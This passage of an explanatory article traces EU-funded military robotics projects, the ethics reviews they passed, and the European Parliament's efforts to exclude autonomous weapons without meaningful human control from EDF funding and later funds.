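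ARTUS developed a small swarm of ground vehicles to carry loads or observe for an infantry platoon. The European Defence Agency's *EDA-managed project develops demonstrator for intelligent swarm of robots* (2023) reports that the demonstrator consisted of two robots. They could avoid obstacles and each other, and follow either a set path or a soldier whose position they received. If one broke down or lost contact, the other could continue, but a single operator directed the whole group and chose its destinations and tasks.

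Governments had supported military research like this before the pilot project put EU budget money into it by funding EuroSWARM in 2016. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019), a network of research institutes, lists a simulation, run through the EDA from 2007 to 2010, of robots coordinating their own operations. Fraunhofer and a company of the German arms group Diehl took part in it, and both names appear again in ARTUS.

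The third 2019 project, INTERACT, aimed to make unmanned systems from different manufacturers work together. Manufacturers had each used their own standards, so one company's control station could not necessarily operate another's drone. The European Defence Agency's *INTERoperability Standards for Unmanned Armed ForCes SysTems (INTERACT)* (2021) lists 19 participants from 11 countries, led by Fraunhofer. They were to prepare a standard that would also cover "autonomous swarms". They tested their recommendations in a tabletop exercise in March 2023, according to the European Defence Agency's *EDA-led project shapes standards for unmanned systems* (2023). Players simulated handing an unmanned vehicle from one control station to another, including one belonging to an allied country. Defence Industry Europe notes that a full standard was beyond the scope of the study, which ended with a roadmap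 for developing one.

### The ethics review

Before the EDA signed a PADR grant, outside experts reviewed the ethical, legal and societal aspects (ELSA) of the proposal. The public could see little of this until someone asked for the reports and complained to the European Ombudsman about how much the agency had withheld. In November 2019 the Ombudsman, O'Reilly, proposed that the agency release more of the reports on projects it had funded. In a letter titled *Complaint 1529/2019/MG*, the agency's chief executive, Domecq (2020), agreed and enclosed fuller versions of the reports on seven projects. The agency continued to withhold individual reviewers' reports, to protect the reviewers from outside pressure, and anything about unsuccessful bids. O'Reilly accepted both exceptions.

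The reports show that in the 2017 review, three experts first answered a table of yes-or-no questions. If every answer was no, they had to clear the proposal at once. Otherwise they wrote an analysis and could add non-binding recommendations. They could then ask for more information, clear the proposal, or clear it on conditions that applicants had to meet before signature or accept as part of the grant agreement. Finally, they rated the proposal's sensitivity as normal or high and decided whether the project would need an ethics check while it was running.

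Most of the questions on the ethics form would suit a medical study. Reviewers had to record whether participants were volunteers, children or patients, whether the research used human tissue, and what personal data it collected. They also had to consider harm to the environment and possible misuse of the results. For arms control, a note referred them to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1899 declarations against asphyxiating gas and expanding bullets. The form had no question about autonomy, target selection or human control. Reviewers could raise these subjects only under "other ethics issues" or in their written analysis.

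In November 2017, OCEAN2020's reviewers wrote that it was unclear who would be accountable for an accident, and suggested that it might be the programmer, the contractor that supplied the system or a commander who had deliberately failed to intervene. But they named no other ethics issues, answered "no" on potential misuse and cleared the proposal without conditions. They recommended a code of conduct and an independent ethics check at the midpoint and before the final results.

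Reviewers were stricter with other projects. VESTLIFE was developing a bulletproof vest, and its reviewers saw potential for misuse and rated the project highly sensitive because volunteers would test the vest. PYTHIA, a project worth less than €1 million that used software to forecast technology trends, had to appoint an ethics advisory board. Its reviewers asked whether it was ethical for machines to decide which trends deserved priority. OCEAN2020's reviewers did not ask how much its unmanned vehicles would decide autonomously, although they had more reason than PYTHIA's reviewers to ask about machine decisions.

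The report on TALOS, a military laser project from the 2018 calls, was more demanding. Its reviewers noted that a laser beam can reflect or scatter, which makes it harder to spare civilians, especially in a city, and they warned about an international ban on blinding laser weapons. They cleared the proposal only on conditions, including a risk assessment focused on military ethics and a manager with experience of the law of armed conflict. They also called for ethics checks in months 18 and 36.

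One reason for the difference is that reviewers could hold TALOS to a specific treaty, while no treaty banned autonomous weapons. The review also seems to have become stricter between 2017 and 2018, after the largest unmanned project had passed it. SOLOMON, a study of supply risks in the defence industry that was reviewed at about the same time as TALOS, had to appoint an adviser competent in military ethics too.

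### What would carry over to weapons

There is no evidence that any of the seven projects built software to decide whether to attack. The accusation that the EU was funding robotic weapons applies to OCEAN2020's simulations involving weapons, but not to the other six projects, which worked on sensing, navigation and coordination.

Still, some of that work would carry over easily to weapons. EuroSWARM's method of assigning drones to targets would work for strikes if the score measured how well a munition, rather than a camera, suited each target. A weapon choosing among ships would need the kind of automatic classification that OCEAN2020 applied to video. The call that INTERACT won also invited work on "plug-and-play" interfaces for changing a vehicle's payload. If such a standard covered weapons, an army could replace a camera with a missile more cheaply.

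Civil research can also be reused in weapons, so possible reuse is a weak objection to the PADR in particular. Horizon 2020 could already fund dual-use robotics, and EuroSWARM flew commercially available drones. A stronger objection is that the programme paid for research on military tasks, with arms companies taking part, and that the form used to review this research in 2017 had no question on autonomy.

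The hardest task for an autonomous weapon is judging whether soldiers may lawfully attack a target, and none of these projects attempted it. EuroSWARM might give the same threat rating to an enemy scout and a lost driver who circles the base and stops to read a map. As long as a commander checks the drone's video before acting, the mistake wastes a few minutes. The same mistake could kill the driver if an army armed the drones and let the rating trigger an attack, which would require little change to the software.

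## How Parliament came to exclude some autonomous weapons from funding

Members had no vote on the PADR's work programmes, but the development programme that followed, the EDIDP, needed a regulation, which gave them their first chance to write a prohibition into law. The Commission proposed that regulation on 7 June 2017, and members of the industry committee first argued over whether to have the programme at all. In the European Parliament's *Amendments 35–253* (2017), five Social Democrats from Germany and Austria proposed rejecting the regulation. They objected that the Commission had relied solely on the treaty article on industry, although the programme also aimed at strategic autonomy. Eight members of GUE/NGL wanted to reject it because of Article 41(2), which keeps some military spending off the EU budget. Reinhard Bütikofer, a German member who handled the file for the Greens/EFA,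 proposed a cooperation programme without EU money for the industry. He cited the Commission's estimate that poor cooperation cost governments €25–100 billion a year.

### The exclusion that disappeared from the EDIDP

The committee backed the programme in early 2018. The Greens voted against it, but a majority accepted their demand to exclude weapons of mass destruction, landmines, cluster munitions and future autonomous weapons from the funding, according to Greens/EFA's *EU plans financial injection for bloated arms industry*. The committee rejected the group's other proposal, a legal framework for armed drones that would have tied EU money to strict compliance with international law. Bütikofer called the rejection incomprehensible. The committee probably treated the two proposals differently because European forces already used armed drones, whereas excluding autonomous weapons required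 no government to give anything up.

The exclusion was dropped in negotiations with the Council. European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1092 establishing the European Defence Industrial Development Programme* (2018) dates the informal agreement to May 2018 and the Parliament's final vote to July. EUobserver reported that, in the week of that vote, the Parliament postponed a debate on autonomous weapons to make room for one on road safety, although this was the last session before a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons.

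Article 6(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1092* (2018) bars funding for a product only if international law prohibits its use, development or production. No treaty banned autonomous weapons, so the article did not exclude them. They appear only in recital 14, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but do not create obligations. The recital covers products designed for "lethal strikes without any human control over the engagement decisions" and makes their eligibility "subject to developments in international law". The European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP) could therefore in principle pay for such weapons until governments agreed on a treaty banning them.

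Recital 21 goes further and protects armed drones, even though some members had asked for rules on them. It notes that member states use unmanned craft to strike military targets, that EU funds had already supported research and development associated with such systems, and that nothing in the regulation should hinder their legitimate use.

### The resolution of September 2018

On 12 September 2018 the Parliament adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Six political groups, from the EPP to GUE/NGL, had jointly tabled it. According to the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an online summary, members wanted EU governments to agree on a common position before a meeting that November on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states discuss these weapons. They argued that humans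 must remain central to lethal decisions, and that badly written code or a cyberattack could make a weapon malfunction.

Members also said they were willing to take the same position on the EDF as they had on the EDIDP. The summary dates the EDIDP position to 13 March 2013, but the Commission did not propose the EDIDP until 2017. The right year is almost certainly 2018, since the Greens expected negotiations with the Council to open in mid-March. The date matters because the March position contained the exclusion, while the text that members approved in July did not. In September, members were therefore promising to secure in the larger EDF the exclusion they had just given up in the EDIDP.

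The huge majority for the resolution is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because members could support it without cancelling a project or withdrawing a weapon from any army. The resolution was not binding, and members stated in it that EU forces did not operate any lethal autonomous weapons.

### Three versions of the text

The Commission had proposed the EDF in June 2018, a month after the EDIDP deal, and had reused the EDIDP's recital on autonomous weapons almost word for word. Two S&D members tried to close the gap. Eugen Freund, an Austrian, proposed adding that such weapons "should be excluded from Union funding", as Parltrack's *66 Amendments of Eugen FREUND related to 2018/0254(COD)* (2018) shows. Edouard Martin, from France, proposed banning funding until states adopted a binding convention prohibiting the weapons. Read literally, his wording in Parltrack's *Activities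 of Edouard MARTIN related to 2018/0254(COD)* would lift the funding ban as soon as states adopted the treaty, possibly years before the treaty took effect and the general rule on illegal weapons applied.

Both amendments concerned the recital. The Parliament then put an exclusion into the binding part of the law, and negotiators later changed its wording. Anna Turek traces these changes in *The European Defence Fund* (2024), a discussion paper for Article 36, an organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons.

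| | Commission's recital (2018) | Parliament's first amendment | Final Article 10(6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing human control | Any control over the decision to engage | Meaningful control over the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking | The possibility for meaningful control over selection and engagement |
| Targets | Not limited | Individual targets of any kind | Humans |
| Exception | None | None mentioned | Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures |
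| Consequence | Depends on future international law | No funding | No funding |

The text members voted on in April 2019 already contained the final wording, which passed into Regulation 2021/697 unchanged in substance. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, recital 10 also keeps the Commission's sentence about developments in international law, but without its example of weapons that strike with no human control. The exclusion follows that sentence in place of the example.

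Article 10(6) is clearly better for the Parliament than the Commission's recital, because it applies whether or not governments ever agree on a treaty, but it is considerably weaker than the Parliament's own first amendment. The word "possibility" changes the test from how soldiers control a weapon to whether its design would let them control it. The words "against humans" leave out attacks on objects, which matters more for some weapons than for others.

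Under the first amendment, a swarm of drones that finds and destroys vehicles without human approval could get no money, because a vehicle is an individual target and nobody controls the choice. Under Article 10(6), the developer could argue that the swarm is eligible because it strikes machines, not humans. That argument is plainly right for a driverless supply truck and poor for a truck carrying soldiers, but the regulation does not settle whether a strike on a crewed vehicle counts as a strike against humans. The developer could also avoid the question by adding a mode in which an operator approves each attack, because control would then be possible even if an army never used that mode.

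The first amendment might also have been too broad. Read literally, it could have excluded funding for new anti-missile guns on ships, which can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically because the crew has only seconds to respond. Members probably did not intend this, since several European navies already had such guns when the Parliament declared that EU forces operated no lethal autonomous weapons. Article 10(6) removes the doubt because its exclusion covers only strikes against humans and it allows funding for defensive countermeasures.

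The double protection makes the defensive exception harder to interpret. A gun that shoots only at missiles does not need an exception from a rule about striking humans. Negotiators may have added the exception for reassurance. If it has any practical effect, it must cover defensive systems that do strike humans, such as an automatic gun that fires at people who approach a base's fence. Turek leaves the scope of the exception to a separate analysis.

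The hardest case is a small munition that circles over an area, picks out a soldier and attacks unless its operator presses an abort button. Under the first amendment, officials would have to ask whether the operator really controls the selection and the attack. If the operator sees no video and knows only that the munition is about to dive, they should conclude that the operator does not. The abort button helps the developer much more under Article 10(6), because it makes some control possible. The control must still be meaningful, so a button that works for half a second should not be enough. But a munition with a good video link and a ten-second delay would probably qualify for funding, even if in practice one operator supervised thirty of them and could not watch them all.

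### The ethics mechanism and the final votes

On 12 December 2018 the Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the EDF by 337 votes to 178, with 109 abstentions. It wanted a budget of €11.5 billion in 2018 prices, according to its *European Defence Fund 2021–2027* (2018), but the fund eventually received much less.

Much of the argument that day concerned Article 7, on ethics. The Greens and the S&D tried to let the Commission reject a project on ethical grounds even after validating it, according to Agence Europe's *European Defence Fund, European Parliament ready for negotiations with Council*. They seem to have failed, as the Parliament's summary of the text agreed in 2019 mentions no such power. Members had proposed stronger measures in committee. Freund wanted a majority of the Parliament to be able to demand an ethics assessment, and wanted to require the Commission to reject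 unethical projects, which the Commission's draft only allowed it to do. Martin proposed a published ethics certificate for every project and a public list of the experts. He also wanted the Parliament to vote before the Commission could terminate a project, which would have given members a say but made a bad project harder to stop.

Martin's amendments on the work programmes concerned who would decide what the fund paid for. The Commission had proposed to adopt these programmes as implementing acts, which a committee of national representatives examines and the Parliament cannot veto. Martin proposed delegated acts, which the Parliament can block, but the final law kept implementing acts. Members had complained in 2017 about secrecy in the PADR, and under the much larger permanent fund they still had no vote on the research topics.

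The Greens called this scandalous. In Greens/EFA's *European Defence Fund boost for the defence industry with no Parliamentary scrutiny*, Bütikofer complained that the Parliament had refused to supervise more than €13 billion of spending, the fund's expected size in current prices. The complaint is fair about the choice of projects, although members kept their vote on the annual budget. He called the exclusion of "killer robots" the "only glimmer of hope" in the deal. But his claim that no EU money could go to them is too strong, because the clause does not cover attacks on objects and may not cover some defensive weapons.

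Members approved the deal on 18 April 2019 by 328 votes to 231, with 19 abstentions. Support had barely changed since December, but there were 53 more votes against and 90 fewer abstentions. Apparently, many who had abstained in December to await the negotiations were disappointed by the result. EUBulletin's *European Defence Fund* (2019) reported that supporters defended the fund on other grounds. Zdzisław Krasnodębski, the Polish conservative who steered the law through the Parliament, said it would stop governments wasting money on duplicate equipment and would create jobs. Françoise Grossetête, a French member of the EPP, spoke of a victory over "ideological opponents". Neither vote measures opinion on autonomous weapons, because members were voting on the whole fund. The Greens, for example, attacked the fund but claimed credit for the clause on autonomous weapons.

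### What the clause is worth

Turek considers the EDF Regulation the first legally binding act at international level to address autonomy in weapons explicitly. She points out that it already excludes weapons that international law prohibits, so lawmakers would not have needed a separate rule on autonomous weapons if they had thought existing law sufficient. All 27 governments voted for the regulation, although some had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks in Geneva, or had argued that special rules on weapons that target people were unnecessary or unworkable. These governments have now accepted the term as a workable legal test, which leaves them in a weaker position to call it unworkable in those talks.

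That argument has force, but the unanimous vote is weaker evidence for it than Turek suggests. The governments were approving a fund worth almost €8 billion, and few would have given it up over one paragraph. The clause also applies only to the EU budget, so a government that wants an autonomous weapon may still develop it with national money, as Turek acknowledges.

Critics who find the clause too narrow object mainly to the words "against humans", because an autonomous weapon that attacks buildings or vehicles can kill civilians without aiming at a person. Turek herself warns against treating the wording as an end point, and the Greens continued to call for a worldwide ban. In 2022 the Parliament also asked for negotiations on a treaty against fully autonomous weapons.

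The opposite objection is that the clause limits European industry for no good reason. Weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians are already illegal, and the general rule in Article 10(6) bars funding for them. On this view, the additional test excludes only weapons that an army could use lawfully. Because the regulation does not define this test, cautious companies may also avoid projects that would have qualified, while competitors outside the EU face no such condition. This objection assumes that officials can tell in advance whether a weapon will be lawful in use, but a munition might distinguish soldiers from civilians on a test range and fail in a crowded town, where a human who can intervene is most useful.

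The Parliament was less united on military AI more broadly. In January 2021, according to Janes, it voted 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions, to adopt a report by the French member Gilles Lebreton. Lebreton wanted humans to be able to correct or disable AI systems that behaved unexpectedly. His report also covered civil uses, so the smaller majority does not show that support for excluding autonomous weapons had fallen.

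### How the Commission reviews projects

Under the EDF, applicants first assess the ethics of their own proposals. The Commission, helped by independent experts, then screens the proposals and examines more closely those that raise serious issues. Any conditions go into the grant agreement.

The questions suit weapons much better than those in the 2017 PADR review, whose form had no question about autonomy. According to Turek, applicants must state which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. If the AI supports human decisions, applicants must explain how people will "maintain meaningful control over the most important aspects" of the decision. Someone must also remain responsible for the consequences, and users must be able to trace how the system reached a result.

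But the company applying for the grant gives the first answers, and it is still unclear how officials interpret meaningful human control. Turek recommended inviting EDF officials to international talks to explain how they apply the test. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the clause has stopped any project or whether companies only describe their weapons in terms that satisfy it.

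The number of projects makes this more pressing. The law firm CMS reports that the 2024 calls led to 62 projects with close to €1 billion of EU money, in fields including drones and artificial intelligence. In April 2026 the Commission announced 57 more, worth €1.07 billion. Members are also working on a separate programme, AGILE, to speed up the development and testing of AI and unmanned systems for defence. In *ECR welcomes Parliament position on AGILE Programme to speed up defence innovation*, the conservative ECR group welcomed the committees' position on the programme as a step towards "more industry-driven" innovation.

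Critics also worry about what happens to the technology after a project ends. *The EU Defence Omnibus is now law*, by the campaign group The Good Lobby, argues that new rules on general licences for moving military products between EU countries will make it harder for governments to track where components for drones and autonomous systems end up. Article 10(6) does not help with this, since it controls only what the EU pays to develop.

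### After 2027

The separation between civil and military research, which had made the pilot project necessary, is also weakening. In September 2025 the industry committee voted by 63 to 5, with four abstentions, to let the current Horizon Europe programme support civil applications with potential military uses (ERA Portal Austria, 2025). The full Parliament approved the wider package, which also amended the EDF, by 519 votes to 119 on 16 December (Agence Europe, *European Parliament validates interinstitutional agreement on ‘mini-omnibus’ of legislative amendments*, 2025).

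The Commission wants to replace the EDF from 2028 with part of a much larger European Competitiveness Fund. The new law would repeal Regulation 2021/697, including Article 10(6). The Commission's proposed eligibility rules for defence did not exclude autonomous weapons. The governments added an exclusion in their negotiating position of 16 June 2026, but did not copy Article 10(6).

In the Council of the EU's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026), the new paragraph 19a of Article 51 denies funding for a lethal autonomous weapon if no "responsible chain of human command and control" covers its use, or if armed forces could not use it without breaking international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. It omits the earlier reference to "meaningful human control", the limit to strikes against humans and the exception for defensive systems.

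This exclusion covers more kinds of weapon but sets weaker requirements for them. It now applies to the swarm that attacks vehicles, whether or not anyone is inside them. But a commander who orders the launch and answers for the result arguably satisfies the requirement for a responsible chain of command, even if nobody can influence which vehicles the drones attack. The anti-personnel munition might meet that requirement even without its abort button. The second condition adds little, because a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already illegal, and the paragraph excludes illegal weapons separately. The Council's wording is weaker than the present law on the central question of who decides on each target.

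EU governments have a mandate for talks with the Parliament, as The Brussels Times' *EU advances plan to consolidate funding tools, pushing clean tech, defence* (2026) explains. They also want more control over which defence projects receive grants. The EPP's Christian Ehler and the S&D's Dan Nica are leading the Parliament's work. Their draft report of April 2026 proposes €13 billion for defence research and innovation, according to Science|Business' *MEPs propose well-rounded defence R&D instruments*. SwissCore's *Shaping the next MFF* listed a committee vote in September and a vote of the full Parliament in October. Members who want to keep meaningful human control have to secure it in these negotiations, as they did in 2018 and 2019.

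They would also have to look beyond the defence chapter. In the Council's text, defence research formally implements the next Horizon Europe programme for 2028–2034 but follows the Competitiveness Fund's rules, including Article 51, which appears to apply only to money from the fund's defence section. If a laboratory used an ordinary Horizon Europe grant to develop dual-use software that recognises people from the air, the exclusion would not cover the grant unless lawmakers added a similar exclusion to the Horizon Europe regulation.
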